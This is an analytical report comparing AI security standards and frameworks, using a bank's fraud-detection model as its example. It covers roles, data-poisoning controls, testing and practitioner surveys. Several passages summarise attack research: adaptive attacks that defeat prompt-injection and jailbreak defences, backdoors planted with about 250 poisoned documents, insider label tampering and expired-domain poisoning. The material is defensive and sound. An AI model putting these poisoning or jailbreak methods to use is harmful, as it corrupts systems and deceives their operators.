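Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) mixes people and organisations in one list of roles. The January 2025 version of its guide, *Generative AI Models* (Alt, Ibisch and colleagues, 2023), defines a Developer as any individual who helps to develop a model or its surroundings, including someone who only fine-tunes a model or configures a chatbot by writing instructions for it. An Operator can be a person or a legal entity such as a company. An employee who writes a chatbot's instructions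 is therefore a Developer under the BSI's definition, but under ETSI's standard the employer would normally hold that role.

### The bank under each scheme

The next table applies the published definitions to the bank. A lawyer or auditor might dispute some of the entries.

| Scheme | Bank | Model's maker | Cloud company | Bank's data team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Developer, System Operator and Data Custodian | Developer | None for plain hosting; System Operator if it deploys the model for the bank | No separate role, though part of the team may act as Data Custodian |
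| EU AI Act | Provider and deployer of the fraud system | Provider of the general-purpose model | None for plain hosting | None |
| NIST AI RMF | Governance and oversight, through its management | Third-party entity | Third-party entity | AI design and AI development |
| AI Controls Matrix | Application Provider and AI Customer; possibly Model Provider | Model Provider | Cloud Service Provider; possibly Orchestrated Service Provider | None |
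| SecMLOps | Business stakeholder, through its management | None | None | Data scientist, data engineer and other technical roles |

The schemes disagree most about fine-tuning. ETSI's standard classes the bank as a Developer if it adapts a model, just as if it had trained one from scratch. In its planned control overlays, NIST (2026) covers fine-tuning in the volumes on using AI and plans a separate volume for AI developers. An engineer at the bank who had learned from ETSI's standard that the bank was a Developer might well consult NIST's developer volume instead of the ones that cover fine-tuning.

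The AI Act separates the model from the system around it. The bank is the provider of its fraud system because it built the system and put it into service for its own use. It could also become the provider of a general-purpose model by modifying one, but Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the Act does not specify how much modification this takes. The European Commission has tried to fill this gap with guidelines. According to its *General FAQ*, whoever fine-tunes a model becomes its provider only if the fine-tuning takes more than one-third of the computing power used for the original training.

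The bank is very unlikely to exceed this threshold. If the original training took 10^24 arithmetic operations, one-third is about 3.3 × 10^23. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text. Fine-tuning a model of 10 billion parameters on a billion tokens would therefore take about 6 × 10^19 operations, less than 1/5,000 of the threshold. Even if the bank exceeded the threshold, it would only have to document its own changes and new training data. However, the guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle what the Act means.

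The AI Controls Matrix uses the word "distributes" in its definition of a Model Provider. The bank trains a model but does not distribute it, so on a literal reading it is not a Model Provider. It still faces the risks of training, because an insider who changed the labels on old transactions could teach the model to overlook a certain kind of fraud. It would be sensible for the bank to read the controls for Model Providers too. Reading only the material for Application Providers, its more obvious role, could give it the wrong emphasis. For risk-based audits, the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) tells Application Providers to concentrate on integration, checks on inputs and outputs, and protection of users.

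The cloud company has a role of its own only in the matrix. If it merely rents out servers, it is a Cloud Service Provider. If it also manages the scaling of the model and its connections to other software, it is probably an Orchestrated Service Provider as well, because the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)* include both tasks in that role's audit policies. In ETSI's standard, the cloud company is a System Operator if it deploys the model for the bank under contract. Otherwise the standard affects it only through the bank, which should make sure that their contract supports compliance. This is only a recommendation, so the bank could conform without such a contract, but it would still have to meet its own duties on servers it doesn't control.

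The bank also can't infer much about its security duties from its role under the AI Act. The credit-scoring entry in the Act's list of high-risk uses, reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex I*, expressly excludes systems that detect financial fraud. The cybersecurity duty in Article 15 therefore doesn't apply to the bank, even though it is a provider. That could change if the bank began using the model's output to decide who gets a loan. According to Mondaq's *High Risk AI in Financial Services*, the exception holds only where fraud detection is the main purpose. Under ETSI's standard, a Developer has the same duties whether its model blocks payments or recommends films, although some provisions call only for "proportionate" protection or let the organisation weigh costs.

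The open-weight model creates a further gap, because its maker may owe the bank very little, leaving the bank to do much of the checking. The Act normally requires the provider of a general-purpose model to give documentation to companies that build on it. According to the European Commission, providers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk. An open-weight model qualifies only if its licence also lets anyone use, modify and distribute it, and its maker publishes information about its architecture and use. Under ETSI's standard, Developers only "should" pass documentation to the System Operators downstream, but the bank "shall" rerun evaluations on a released model before using it and "shall" justify in writing any decision to use a poorly documented one.

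The data team has no role of its own in the schemes that sort organisations, except where some of its members act as Data Custodian, but it is central in the AI RMF. NIST's *Audience* recommends, as a best practice, separating the people who build and use a model from those who verify and validate it. A large bank probably has a department that can check the data team's work, but a small lender might have to hire somebody from outside.

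### Problems in the wording of ETSI's roles

The role definitions in EN 304 223 can be read in more than one way in several places, which breaks ETSI's own rule of one possible interpretation. Some of these faults are easy to miss.

The most obvious fault is in the definition of Affected entities, which covers individuals and technologies that are "not directly affected" by AI systems or by decisions based on their output. Read literally, this includes most people but excludes those who matter most, the people who are directly affected. If an attacker tampers with the bank's model and it blocks a customer's card, the customer is directly affected and so is not an Affected entity. The customer is probably not an End-user either, because they don't use the fraud system. The recommendation to support End-users and Affected Entities during an incident would then not cover this customer.

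The drafters can hardly have meant this. NIST's appendix has a nearly identical definition, which also says that these individuals do not necessarily interact with the system, but it covers people "directly or indirectly affected". Somebody probably garbled the phrase while adapting it. The UK code contains the same mistake, so it was carried over from a national code into a European Standard. Restoring NIST's phrase would fix it.

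The ambiguity of "developer" is a less visible problem. With a capital letter, the word normally means an organisation such as the bank, although the definition also covers individuals. Provision 5.1.1-2.2 requires organisations to train lower-case "developers" in secure coding for AI, which must mean their own programmers. A reader who missed the difference might think that the bank had to train the company that made its model. The definition also leaves a data scientist at the bank in some doubt whether a Developer's duties are the bank's or her own.

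The term "Data Custodian" is also used at both levels. Its definition covers businesses, organisations and individuals, but when a Data Custodian is part of a Developer's organisation, provision 5.1.2-1.1 requires the Developer to include it in internal discussions. This makes sense for the bank if the Data Custodian is its data protection office or whichever team controls access to the transactions, but not if it is the whole bank, which would then have to include itself in its own discussions.

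Nearly every principle in the standard opens with a line that lists the roles it primarily applies to. Readers will naturally use these lines to decide which pages to read, but the lines do not always match the provisions underneath:

- Principle 5, on protecting assets, lists Developers, System Operators and Data Custodians. Provision 5.2.1-4 also requires End-users to protect sensitive data.
- Principle 2, on secure design, lists only System Operators and Developers. Provision 5.1.2-5 requires Data Custodians to make sure that the use of the system suits the sensitivity of its training data.
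- Principle 7, on the supply chain, lists Data Custodians, but none of its provisions mentions them.
- Principle 10, on communication with End-users, has no such line.

The word "primarily" makes the first two mismatches defensible, but they still matter to readers with narrow roles, who have the most to gain from skipping pages. The bank's fraud analysts, who handle customers' transactions, are End-users. If the bank relied on the opening lines, it could easily overlook the only provision that names End-users among those who must act. That provision is also odd, because End-users include consumers at home, who are unlikely to read the standard.

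The distinction between Developers and System Operators is also unclear. Adapting a model makes an organisation a Developer, but provision 5.2.3-2 addresses System Operators that "use or adapt" models. The bank avoids this problem because it holds both roles. A firm that adjusts a client's model while installing it can't be sure whether it has become a Developer and taken on all of a Developer's duties.

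The UK code includes a table of typical organisations, but it introduces a contradiction. One row classes an organisation that creates an AI system for in-house use as a likely Developer. The code's definition, however, makes an organisation that creates and deploys its own model both a Developer and a System Operator, and another row gives both roles to software vendors that do the same. If the bank used the table alone, it might skip its duties as a System Operator, such as logging the system's activity. The table also puts vendors that sell models without developing or deploying them outside the code's likely scope. ETSI left the table out of EN 304 223, whose text leaves open whether such vendors are covered.

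A careful reader can correct most of these faults by inferring what the drafters meant. That takes time and some confidence, and two careful readers may correct them differently.

### Should roles be broad or narrow?

The best argument for broad roles is that they fit almost any supply chain. A bank, a hospital and a games studio build AI systems in very different ways, but each can ask whether it adapts a model, deploys one or controls the data. An organisation that does several of these takes on each of those roles. Broad roles also still apply when technology and job titles change. Zhang and colleagues list alternative names for several of their eight roles, such as "ML developer" for a data scientist, and companies will probably invent more. A standard that assigned duties to a SecMLOps engineer would be of little use to a firm unfamiliar with that role.

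The drawback of a broad role is that it can cover parties with very different abilities. ETSI requires Developers to document how they obtained public training data, where it came from and how the model uses it. The laboratory that collected the data can do this. The bank, also a Developer, can do it for its own additions but cannot reconstruct what the laboratory collected years earlier. ETSI acknowledges that some Developers' duties apply less to systems with open-source models, but it does not mark which ones and refers readers to its implementation guide for more.

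The Center for Inclusive Change raised a similar objection to the second draft of NIST's AI RMF. It argued that the framework's single life cycle suited commissioned, customised systems, such as one for determining health insurance benefits, because the buyer and developer work as one team. The life cycle fitted badly, it said, when a seller builds a product alone, such as a tool for background checks, and the buyer takes it as it is. The buyer then purchases, deploys and monitors the product and handles incidents differently, and different people are involved. An appendix to the final version includes procurement but describes it in one sentence.

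AI experts also distinguish between the parties. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate how responsible different parties were for addressing 24 risks from AI. Over three rounds, the experts could revise their ratings after seeing the reasoning of others. On a scale from 1 to 5, developers of general-purpose AI received median ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks, as did governments, regulators and standards bodies. The people affected by AI mostly received 2 or 3, and the experts assigned comparatively little responsibility to companies that supply computing infrastructure. The study separated developers of general-purpose AI from developers of specialised AI, which ETSI's standard does not do.

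These ratings cover risks as varied as inequality and environmental harm, so they are weak evidence about who should secure a particular system. They also combine a party's ability to address a risk, its obligation to do so, and its part in causing the harm. In the bank's case, these can belong to different parties. The model's maker is best placed to prevent a backdoor in the original model, but once the bank has downloaded it, only the bank can decide whether to trust it with customers' payments.

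The AI Controls Matrix is a compromise, with more specific roles for suppliers and separate guidance for each. This makes the document longer and creates more borderline cases, such as the bank that trains a model without distributing it. Whichever scheme an organisation chooses, it still has to decide which of its own people will do the work. NIST leaves this to the organisation's policies, and warns that risk management will suffer if responsibilities and chains of command are unclear. It would help the bank to write a name beside each provision that applies to it, including those it expects the cloud company to fulfil.

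## How is a control written, and what does it take to follow one?

An employee responsible for a provision still has to work out what to do, how much is enough and what to show an auditor. The provision's wording may answer most of these questions or almost none of them. Some provisions name a single action, such as releasing a hash, while others name a result and let the reader choose the method.

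Nearly all the frameworks cover data poisoning, which makes it useful for comparing them. It also matters to the bank with the fraud model, where an insider could tamper with the labels on old payments.

### The parts of a control

In ETSI's standard EN 304 223, each provision belongs to one of 13 principles, and each principle to one of five life-cycle phases. The standard has 72 numbered provisions, the same total that Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* gave for the April 2025 specification. Of these, 21 are sub-provisions, which have an extra digit. In 5.2.4-2.1, for example, 5.2 is the secure development phase, 5.2.4 is the principle on documenting data, models and prompts, 2 is that principle's second provision, and the final 1 is that provision's first sub-provision.

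Sub-provisions don't always elaborate on the provision they are numbered under. For example, provision 5.1.2-5 requires Data Custodians to make sure that a system's use suits the sensitivity of its training data, but its only sub-provision recommends encouraging employees to report security risks. A sub-provision can also be a recommendation when the provision above it is a requirement. System Operators "shall" adapt their disaster recovery plans to attacks on AI, but only "should" ensure that they can restore a known good state. Readers therefore have to check the verb in every sentence. At least one "shall" appears in 49 provisions, and the other 23 contain only recommendations.

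The AI Controls Matrix spreads each control over several documents. Version 1.1, from June 2026, has 247 control objectives, four more than the original. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) explains that the main spreadsheet gives each objective's type, owner, relevance, life-cycle stage and related threats. A questionnaire with 320 questions is for organisations' self-assessment. Separate guidelines give practical advice for each role, and there are further guidelines for auditors.

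NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile starts from the 106 outcomes in its general Cybersecurity Framework. Each outcome describes a result, such as up-to-date inventories of data, without specifying who should achieve it. The draft adds considerations about AI and gives each outcome a proposed priority from 1 to 3 in each of three focus areas. Keeping backups of data, for instance, has priority 2 for securing AI systems but 3 for using AI in defence and for resisting AI-enabled attacks. Megas and colleagues call the choice of priorities subjective, and NIST has since favoured dropping the priorities.

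MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP lists start from the attack. The table shows how the five documents are built.

| Document | Basic unit | Information attached to it | Example for data poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 304 223 | Provision | Phase, principle, roles, references | 5.2.4-2 |
| AI Controls Matrix | Control objective | Domain, owner, life-cycle stage, threats | DSP-21 |
| Cyber AI Profile | Outcome | Considerations, three priorities, references | ID.AM-07 |
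| MITRE ATLAS | Technique | Tactics, affected types of AI, maturity, mitigations | AML.T0020 |
| OWASP language-model list | Risk | Description, examples, prevention, attack scenarios | LLM04 |

### Recognising the threat

Before the bank can defend against data poisoning, somebody has to realise that it could happen there. Under provision 5.1.3-1 of EN 304 223, Developers and System Operators shall analyse threats and manage security risks. According to the next sentence, this work *should* address attacks specific to AI, such as data poisoning, model inversion (inferring sensitive facts about the training data) and membership inference (finding out whether a particular record was in that data).

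Under a literal reading of the requirement, the bank could meet it with a threat analysis that never mentions data poisoning. An assessor might reasonably object that the analysis had overlooked an obvious threat, but the bank could cite the wording in its defense.

To follow the provision, the reader also needs to know how poisoning happens. MITRE's database *ATLAS* (2020, updated July 2026) is more useful for this. Its entry on training data poisoning covers attackers who add, remove or change samples, alter labels, or manipulate feedback and data collection. The bank could turn this list into questions, such as who can edit a fraud label and whether the outcome of a customer's dispute goes straight into the next round of training.

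MITRE rates the technique "Realized", the highest of three maturity levels, which means attackers have used it in practice. A neighbouring entry, "Poison AI Model", also includes training a model on poisoned data but has the lower rating "Demonstrated". A reader who found only that entry could underestimate the threat.

OWASP's entry, LLM04, covers poisoned data and poisoned models together. It describes the risk, gives common examples, lists preventive measures, and ends with attack scenarios. This order probably suits a developer who has never heard of the attack, because they read about the danger before the measures against it.

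The Cyber AI Profile also calls for the bank to record how likely the threat is and how much harm it could do. The bank can estimate the harm because it knows roughly what undetected fraud costs, but likelihood is much harder to estimate. Vectra AI, a security company, reports in its guide *Data poisoning* that it found no figure for how often poisoning occurs in any analyst report or survey it checked. The bank could instead count the people and systems able to change its training data, which would at least show where it is most exposed.

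### Checking the data

Provision 5.2.1-4.1 requires Developers, Data Custodians and System Operators to apply checks and "sanitisation" to data and inputs when they design a model, and again when they revise it in response to user feedback or continuous learning. The duty depends on their access to the data, which is sensible because the bank can inspect its own transactions but not the text the model's maker used to train the original model.

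The provision does not specify any checks. The bank could look for missing values and duplicate records, find none, and claim to have complied, even though these checks would not detect a carefully relabelled payment.

The timing is also a little unclear, because an organisation often designs a model before it has collected all the data. Guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) is more precise. It puts analysing, labelling and sanitising data in the data collection and processing phase, and testing the trained model in a later one.

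The matrix is much more detailed. Control DSP-21 calls for processes and technical measures to prevent data poisoning and continuously detect it. Under it, the Cloud Security Alliance lists 12 measures for all roles, including defining what makes data "fit for purpose", vetting sources, verifying digital signatures and monitoring data for unusual changes. Application Providers get four further items, but three of these repeat items from the shared list word for word. One shared item is to report strange model behaviour to the model provider, and it presumably applies to the model provider too.

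Most of these items name a task without explaining how to do it. "Set thresholds for deviations," for example, can be hard to follow. Suppose the bank trains on batches of one million transactions, of which 20,000, or 2%, are labeled as fraud. If an insider changes 250 of those labels, the share falls only to 1.975%.

Even if the bank's underlying fraud rate never changed, the number of fraudulent payments in a batch would vary by chance, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of such variation) of √(1,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or 140. A drop of 250 is less than twice that. An alarm sensitive enough to catch it would also go off for about one clean batch in 14, and real fraud rates vary far more than this calculation allows. A better check would compare a sample of labels with the fraud investigators' original decisions. Someone at the bank has to know enough about both statistics and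 fraud to work this out.

The equivalent mitigation in ATLAS is shorter. *Sanitize Training Data*, as copied on PromptRiskDB, advises readers to detect poisoned training data and then remove or repair it. This assumes that they can recognise poisoned data, which is the difficult part. It also recommends a policy for removing explicit or offensive language. That may be worth doing, but it has little to do with poisoning, because poisoned data need not contain such language.

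### Recording where the data came from

EN 304 223 is more concrete about records. Provision 5.2.4-2 requires Developers to document the origin and use of public training data. Sub-provision 5.2.4-2.1 adds that the documentation should include "at a minimum" the source, such as the web address of each page, and the date and time of collection. The wording is odd, because "should" makes this minimum only a recommendation, so a Developer could leave out the dates and still conform.

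The collection dates matter if somebody later reports an attack. Suppose an attacker bought an expired domain in March and replaced its pages with poisoned text. A Developer who collected those pages in January would probably be safe, but one who collected them in April might have the poisoned text. Without the dates, neither could tell whether they were at risk. Even with the date, the second Developer could not confirm the poisoning without a copy or a hash of what they downloaded.

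These two provisions cover only public data, so they do not help against the insider at the bank. Provision 5.1.2-3, which requires Developers to create an audit trail covering the management of datasets, is more relevant. The matrix is clearer. DSP-21 includes a log of who accessed, changed or submitted data, and DSP-20, on the origin of data, has 19 steps that apply to both private and public data. These steps include documenting every transformation and using hashes to validate incoming data.

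The profile's outcome on data inventories, ID.AM-07, also covers changes made to data during training. Software often alters data in memory as it trains a model, for example by rotating an image or removing punctuation, so the stored files don't show exactly what the model learned from. Megas and colleagues suggest recording these changes too. According to PromptRiskDB, the ATLAS mitigation on provenance calls for recording a dataset's source and every modification to it.

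The frameworks agree most closely on the advice to keep such a history. It can help narrow down when an attack happened and which models it affected, though it doesn't stop the attack. An engineer can start keeping one without first learning how to spot a poisoned record. Vectra AI argues that security teams have more influence over who can write to the data than over the poison itself. Vectra AI sells security products, so it is not a neutral source, but its argument is consistent with ETSI's warning that organisations tend to discover poisoned data late or never.

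### Protecting stored data and recovering

Security departments already know how to protect stored files, but they may not expect to find sensitive ones in the development environment, since developers of conventional software can often work with invented data. OWASP's *Development-time threats*, part of the AI Exchange, points out that ML systems need protection in the development environment as well as in the live service, because attackers can poison the data, code and parameters there. It also warns that outside software used for training could tamper with the data.

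The profile treats much of this as familiar work. For data in storage (outcome PR.DS-01), Megas and colleagues say that the usual measures, such as encryption and backups, still apply. These measures help against an intruder who wants to change the bank's files, but not if the data was poisoned before it arrived, because they would preserve the poisoned version.

The same entry states that models will not train well if somebody has tampered with the data. This could mislead a newcomer into taking good accuracy as evidence of clean data. A model with a backdoor can still score normally on every routine test.

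For recovery, outcome PR.DS-11 recommends keeping tested backups of validated models, clean training data and configuration files. The bank would have to know which backup is clean. If the insider began changing labels in May and nobody noticed until September, the bank would need a copy from April, and a policy of deleting backups after 90 days would have destroyed it. Control DSP-23 in the matrix would help, because it includes linking each version of a dataset to the model trained on it.

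### Evidence and expertise

The documents differ considerably in what they would let the bank prove. Most of the table is inferred from their wording, and an experienced assessor might ask for more.

| Document | Evidence that the bank had followed it | Expertise it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| EN 304 223 | A threat analysis, results of data checks, a list of public sources | Enough ML security to choose suitable checks |
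| AI Controls Matrix | Written procedures, change logs, alert settings, records of reviews | Data engineering, statistics, experience with audits |
| Cyber AI Profile | A data inventory, a risk register, a successful restoration from backup | An existing cybersecurity programme, with somebody who understands what AI changes |
| MITRE ATLAS | No set evidence; perhaps a note of which mitigations the bank chose and why | Threat analysis and some machine learning |
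| OWASP language-model list | No set evidence; perhaps test results for the preventive measures | Software development and a basic idea of how models learn |

The matrix helps most with evidence. Sample steps in the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* include verifying that reviews have led to updates of the audit policy in the past 12 months and confirming that a process exists for closing audit findings. An auditor without a background in machine learning could carry out both. However, such steps involve examining policies and records, not attacking the model, so a bank could pass them while using a poisoned model.

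When the Cloud Security Alliance released an earlier version of its *AICM Auditing Guidelines* (2025) for review, it described the auditing steps as neither exhaustive nor prescriptive. Two auditors may therefore ask the same bank for different evidence.

### Which provisions can an assessor check?

ETSI has a separate specification for assessing conformity with EN 304 223, but practitioners usually read the provisions first. The next table ranks seven provisions from easiest to hardest to check, based only on their wording.

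| Provision | What it requires | A possible check | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2.4-1.2 | Release hashes of model components supplied to others | Recompute each hash and compare | Almost nothing |
| 5.2.2-4 | Publish a vulnerability disclosure policy | Find it and try to follow it | Whether it is "clear and accessible" |
| 5.2.4-2 | Document public training data | Choose some files and trace their sources | How much detail is enough |
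| 5.2.1-1 | Keep a comprehensive inventory of assets | Look for assets that it omits | Whether there are other omissions |
| 5.2.1-4.1 | Check and sanitise data | Plant harmless test records in a copy of the data | Which kinds of malicious data to test for |
| 5.2.1-4.2 | Protect confidential data and model parameters proportionately | Compare the protection with the possible harm | What counts as proportionate |
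| 5.1.2-2 | Design systems to withstand adversarial attacks | Attack the system | Which attacks, how strong and for how long |

Two assessors checking the hashes of the same files should reach the same answer within minutes. An assessor can show that the inventory is incomplete by finding one forgotten dataset, but cannot easily prove that nothing is missing. Whether protection is proportionate depends on a judgement about harm, on which the bank and its assessor may well disagree.

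Some provisions are easy to check only on paper. Provision 5.1.1-2 requires organisations to make all staff maintain awareness of the latest AI-related threats. The bank can show that it has such a rule and sent everybody a monthly bulletin, but it is harder to show that the cashiers read the bulletin or learned anything from it.

A provision that is easy to check isn't necessarily important. Hashes don't reveal existing backdoors, while resistance to attacks is close to the whole purpose of the standard. A busy organisation may finish the provisions with obvious evidence and put off the ones that would protect it most. This is a guess, though a plausible one to anybody who has prepared for an audit.

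### Why "withstand" has no clear stopping point

Provision 5.1.2-2 requires Developers and System Operators to ensure that AI systems can withstand adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and system failure. It does not specify the type of attacker, the attacker's budget or an acceptable failure rate. Read strictly, the provision is probably not met by any advanced AI system, which is consistent with the standard's warning about remaining risk, but it can also be read leniently enough that any system that passed a few tests conforms.

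More testing does not settle the matter. Suppose testers try 300 randomly chosen attacks on the bank's model and all of them fail. If each attack had a 1% chance of success, 300 straight failures would happen only about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05), so the testers could be fairly confident that the success rate for attacks of this kind is below 1%. But real attackers do not choose at random. They adjust the attempts that nearly worked and try again, and they need to succeed only once.

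In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 recent defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own rules. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original tests. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. An organisation that had installed one of these defences and repeated the original tests would have had good evidence that it worked, even though adapted attacks could usually defeat it.

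Data poisoning poses a similar problem. Souly, Rando and colleagues, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), planted a backdoor with about 250 malicious documents in models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but about the same number of malicious documents was enough. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, so the result does not show that more harmful behaviour is equally easy to plant. It does suggest that a Developer can't rely on a large dataset for protection, and 250 bad documents are hard to find among many millions.

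The system also changes. Megas and colleagues note that it can be difficult or impossible to predict the effect of changing a model without making the change and testing the result. If the bank tests its model in June and retrains it on new transactions in July, the June results may no longer apply. EN 304 223 recommends new security testing after major updates, but leaves the organisation to decide which updates are major.

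Under provision 5.1.3-1.3 of the standard, System Operators choose controls by considering their cost and the organisation's tolerance for risk. It would be reasonable to apply the same limit to 5.1.2-2, but the standard does not state that it applies there, and 5.1.3-1.3 does not mention Developers.

The bank could set its own stopping point for testing by describing the attacker in advance. For example, it might give independent testers full knowledge of its defences and 10,000 attempts, and let them change only what a customer controls, such as the amount, time and recipient of a payment. The model would pass if it still caught 90% of the fraud. The model could fail this test, and another team could repeat it. Passing would be little evidence of how the model would perform against an attacker with a million attempts or access to the training data, but the bank would know what it had and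 hadn't tested.

### Definitions that could mislead

A reader who is unsure about a provision will naturally turn to the standard's list of definitions. Several of them make matters worse.

EN 304 223 defines "training" as teaching an AI model by exposing it to labelled data. This fits the bank's fraud labels. Taken literally, though, it excludes the first stage of a large language model's learning, which uses ordinary text that nobody has labelled, and it excludes some fraud detectors, which look for unusual payments without any examples of fraud. A specialist might reply that the next word in a sentence serves as the label, but many people looking up "training" for the first time would not think of that.

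The same list has entries for "model training", which does not mention labels, and "training data", which covers any data used to train a model. The standard also explicitly includes generative AI. The narrow definition is therefore almost certainly a mistake, but a team that read only that definition might think it didn't need to document unlabelled text from the web. Deleting the narrow definition would remove the problem. That definition also makes no sense where the standard uses "training" to mean staff courses.

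ETSI's definition of "risk assessment", by contrast, is too broad because it includes mitigating the threats. In ordinary security work, an assessment identifies and evaluates risks, and deciding what to do about them comes afterwards. A bank that assessed an outside component and listed its risks might therefore believe it had met provision 5.1.2-4, when it had done only part of what the definition covers. Another provision calls for both "mitigating controls" and a risk assessment, as if they were separate.

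"Threat modelling" has a similar conflict. The definition places it in design and development, but Provision 5.1.3-1.1 requires it whenever somebody adds or updates a setting at any stage of the life cycle. An operations team that trusted the definition could conclude that its changes to a live system did not require threat modelling.

The scope of the duty to withstand an "adversarial attack" depends on how the term is defined. The definition covers attempts to make a model produce errors or unintended outcomes through specially crafted inputs. Model theft may fall outside it, because a thief can send ordinary questions and collect correct answers. Data poisoning is covered only because it is listed in its own entry as a type of adversarial attack, since "input data" is defined separately as what a model processes in use, not what it learned from.

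"Sanitisation" is defined as cleaning data in a way that ensures its integrity and security. No known method can guarantee this for poisoned data. Nobody could comply with provision 5.2.1-4.1 if the word were taken literally, so readers have to interpret it as a reasonable attempt.

Two cross-references are also confusing. Provision 5.2.1-4 refers readers to clause 5.2.3 for details on securing data, but that clause is about suppliers. Provision 5.2.1-4.1 refers them to clause 5.2.2 for open source, but that clause is about infrastructure and doesn't mention open source. The drafters may have swapped the two numbers, because clause 5.2.2 covers access to training data and clause 5.2.3 covers poorly documented external models, which is the closest the standard comes to discussing open source.

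Some definitions are helpful. A note under "prediction" explains that the word need not refer to the future and can include translating a text, which would otherwise puzzle many newcomers. ETSI also has a terminology document, TS 104 050, whose explanations Cadzow described as meant for both experts and less informed readers. EN 304 223 does not list it among its references, so the people who need it most may never learn that it exists.

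### Why the wording stays general

Publishers have a good reason to avoid detail, because prescriptive text ages quickly. Megas and colleagues deliberately leave "AI" undefined so the profile stays useful as the field changes. In its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)*, the Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to use professional judgement and adapt their procedures because both the technology and the rules are developing rapidly.

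Even a simple description of an attack can go out of date. MITRE revised its entry on data poisoning in July 2026, and the current text includes manipulated feedback and data collection. An older copy on PromptRiskDB mentions only changes to the data and its labels. MITRE can correct its database at any time, but a European Standard takes much longer to change. The formal approval of EN 304 223 alone took from 8 September to 8 December 2025. If the standard had named a particular method for detecting poisoned data, researchers might have found a way around that method before the standard was published.

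General wording can also reflect a division of labour between frameworks. When the Cloud Security Alliance compared its matrix with NIST's AI RMF and generative AI profile, it found full equivalents for only 18 of the matrix's 247 control objectives and none for 110. Bregkou explains that the NIST documents are risk frameworks and intentionally leave infrastructure security to others. The alliance was comparing NIST's work with its own product, but the explanation is fair. Still, a practitioner who picks the wrong document won't find the instructions they need.

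The argument about ageing applies to detection methods, recommended software and lists of known attacks, but hardly to recording the date of a download, keeping a hash of the file, or stating which attacker a system has to resist. Engineers will probably still be able to follow such instructions in ten years. ETSI could change "should include at a minimum" to "shall include" without tying anybody to today's technology. It could also require organisations to write down the terms of their security tests but let them choose the tests.

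## What do practitioners know about machine learning security, and what holds them back?

ETSI's requirement to check and sanitise data is of little use to a reader who has never heard of data poisoning. Since 2020, several groups of researchers have asked practitioners what they know about attacks on ML systems and how they respond to them, without showing the practitioners a framework. Many practitioners knew little about the attacks. Others had heard of them but misjudged what an attacker would need, and some who saw the danger had no time or authority to act on it. Most of the samples are small, and most of the answers date from before many companies began building on language models.

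### How much do practitioners know?

Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives*. At each one, the Microsoft team spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security, sometimes the same person. Eighteen of the organisations had more than 1,000 employees, ten worked in cybersecurity, and all had a fairly mature use of machine learning. These organisations should have been better prepared than most, but only five said they had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning.

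The study's main figure, the number of organisations lacking the right tools to secure their ML systems, is 25 of 28 in the introduction but 22 of 25 in the findings. The findings exclude three government bodies that did not answer the question satisfactorily, while the introduction's figure probably counts them as lacking tools. The share is almost the same either way (89% or 88%), but the interviews support 22 of 25.

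Boenisch, Battis and colleagues (2021), in *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems*, surveyed 83 practitioners online between July and October 2020. The questionnaire asked about four attacks, including poisoning and evasion, and explained each one in case people knew it by another name, but 24% had heard of none of them. About two-thirds called the security of their models important or very important, but they were no better informed than the rest (the correlation was 0.07, close to zero). Awareness was also unrelated to academic degrees, though it correlated moderately (0.36) with years of work with machine learning.

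The quotation in the paper's title is less damning in context, because the participant added that the systems were mainly for research and not in production. But the sample may make practitioners look more aware of security than they are. The researchers advertised a survey on security and privacy awareness and did not pay participants. Only 94 of the 1,471 people who followed the link finished, and they were probably more interested in the subject than the rest.

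Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *Security is not my field, I’m a stats guy* by leaving security out of their advertisement. They hired 21 data scientists and engineers through Upwork, a website for freelancers, and interviewed them for 80 minutes on average. Nearly half did not know about adversarial machine learning, and only one had put a defence in place. Freelancers on one website may not be typical of the profession, but the study probably gives the fairest picture of people who had no prior interest in security.

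Surveys in which people rate their own knowledge are harder to interpret. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 practitioners, of whom 29% claimed to know about adversarial machine learning. As a check, the researchers included an invented attack in which a pattern in the training data deletes the model after training. Participants rated it less relevant than the real attacks, but some still reported high concern about it, so people who worry about an attack do not necessarily understand it.

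In 15 interviews at start-ups, Bieringer and colleagues found that participants' claimed knowledge of security did not always match the knowledge they showed. One participant who claimed no knowledge of security correctly explained how to steal a model by sending the service 100,000 images, collecting the answers and training a copy on them. Another who claimed good knowledge of attacks on models spoke of poisoning as if it affected only neural networks.

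### Mistaking attacks on models for break-ins

Bieringer and colleagues asked each participant to draw the workflow of a real project and mark where it could be attacked. When the discussion turned to particular attacks, many of the answers drifted into ordinary computer security:

- Evasion requires only the ability to submit an input. One participant thought the attacker would have to know how and where the company deployed its model and which keys it used.
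- In membership inference, the attacker works from the model's answers. Another participant thought it possible only for somebody who had broken in and logged on to the company's computers.
- A third took "backdoor" to mean malicious code in a Python module. That is a real threat, but a different one from a model that has learned a hidden trigger.
- A fourth thought that a poisoner would have to get through Google's cloud infrastructure, although the attack would arrive in data that users uploaded.

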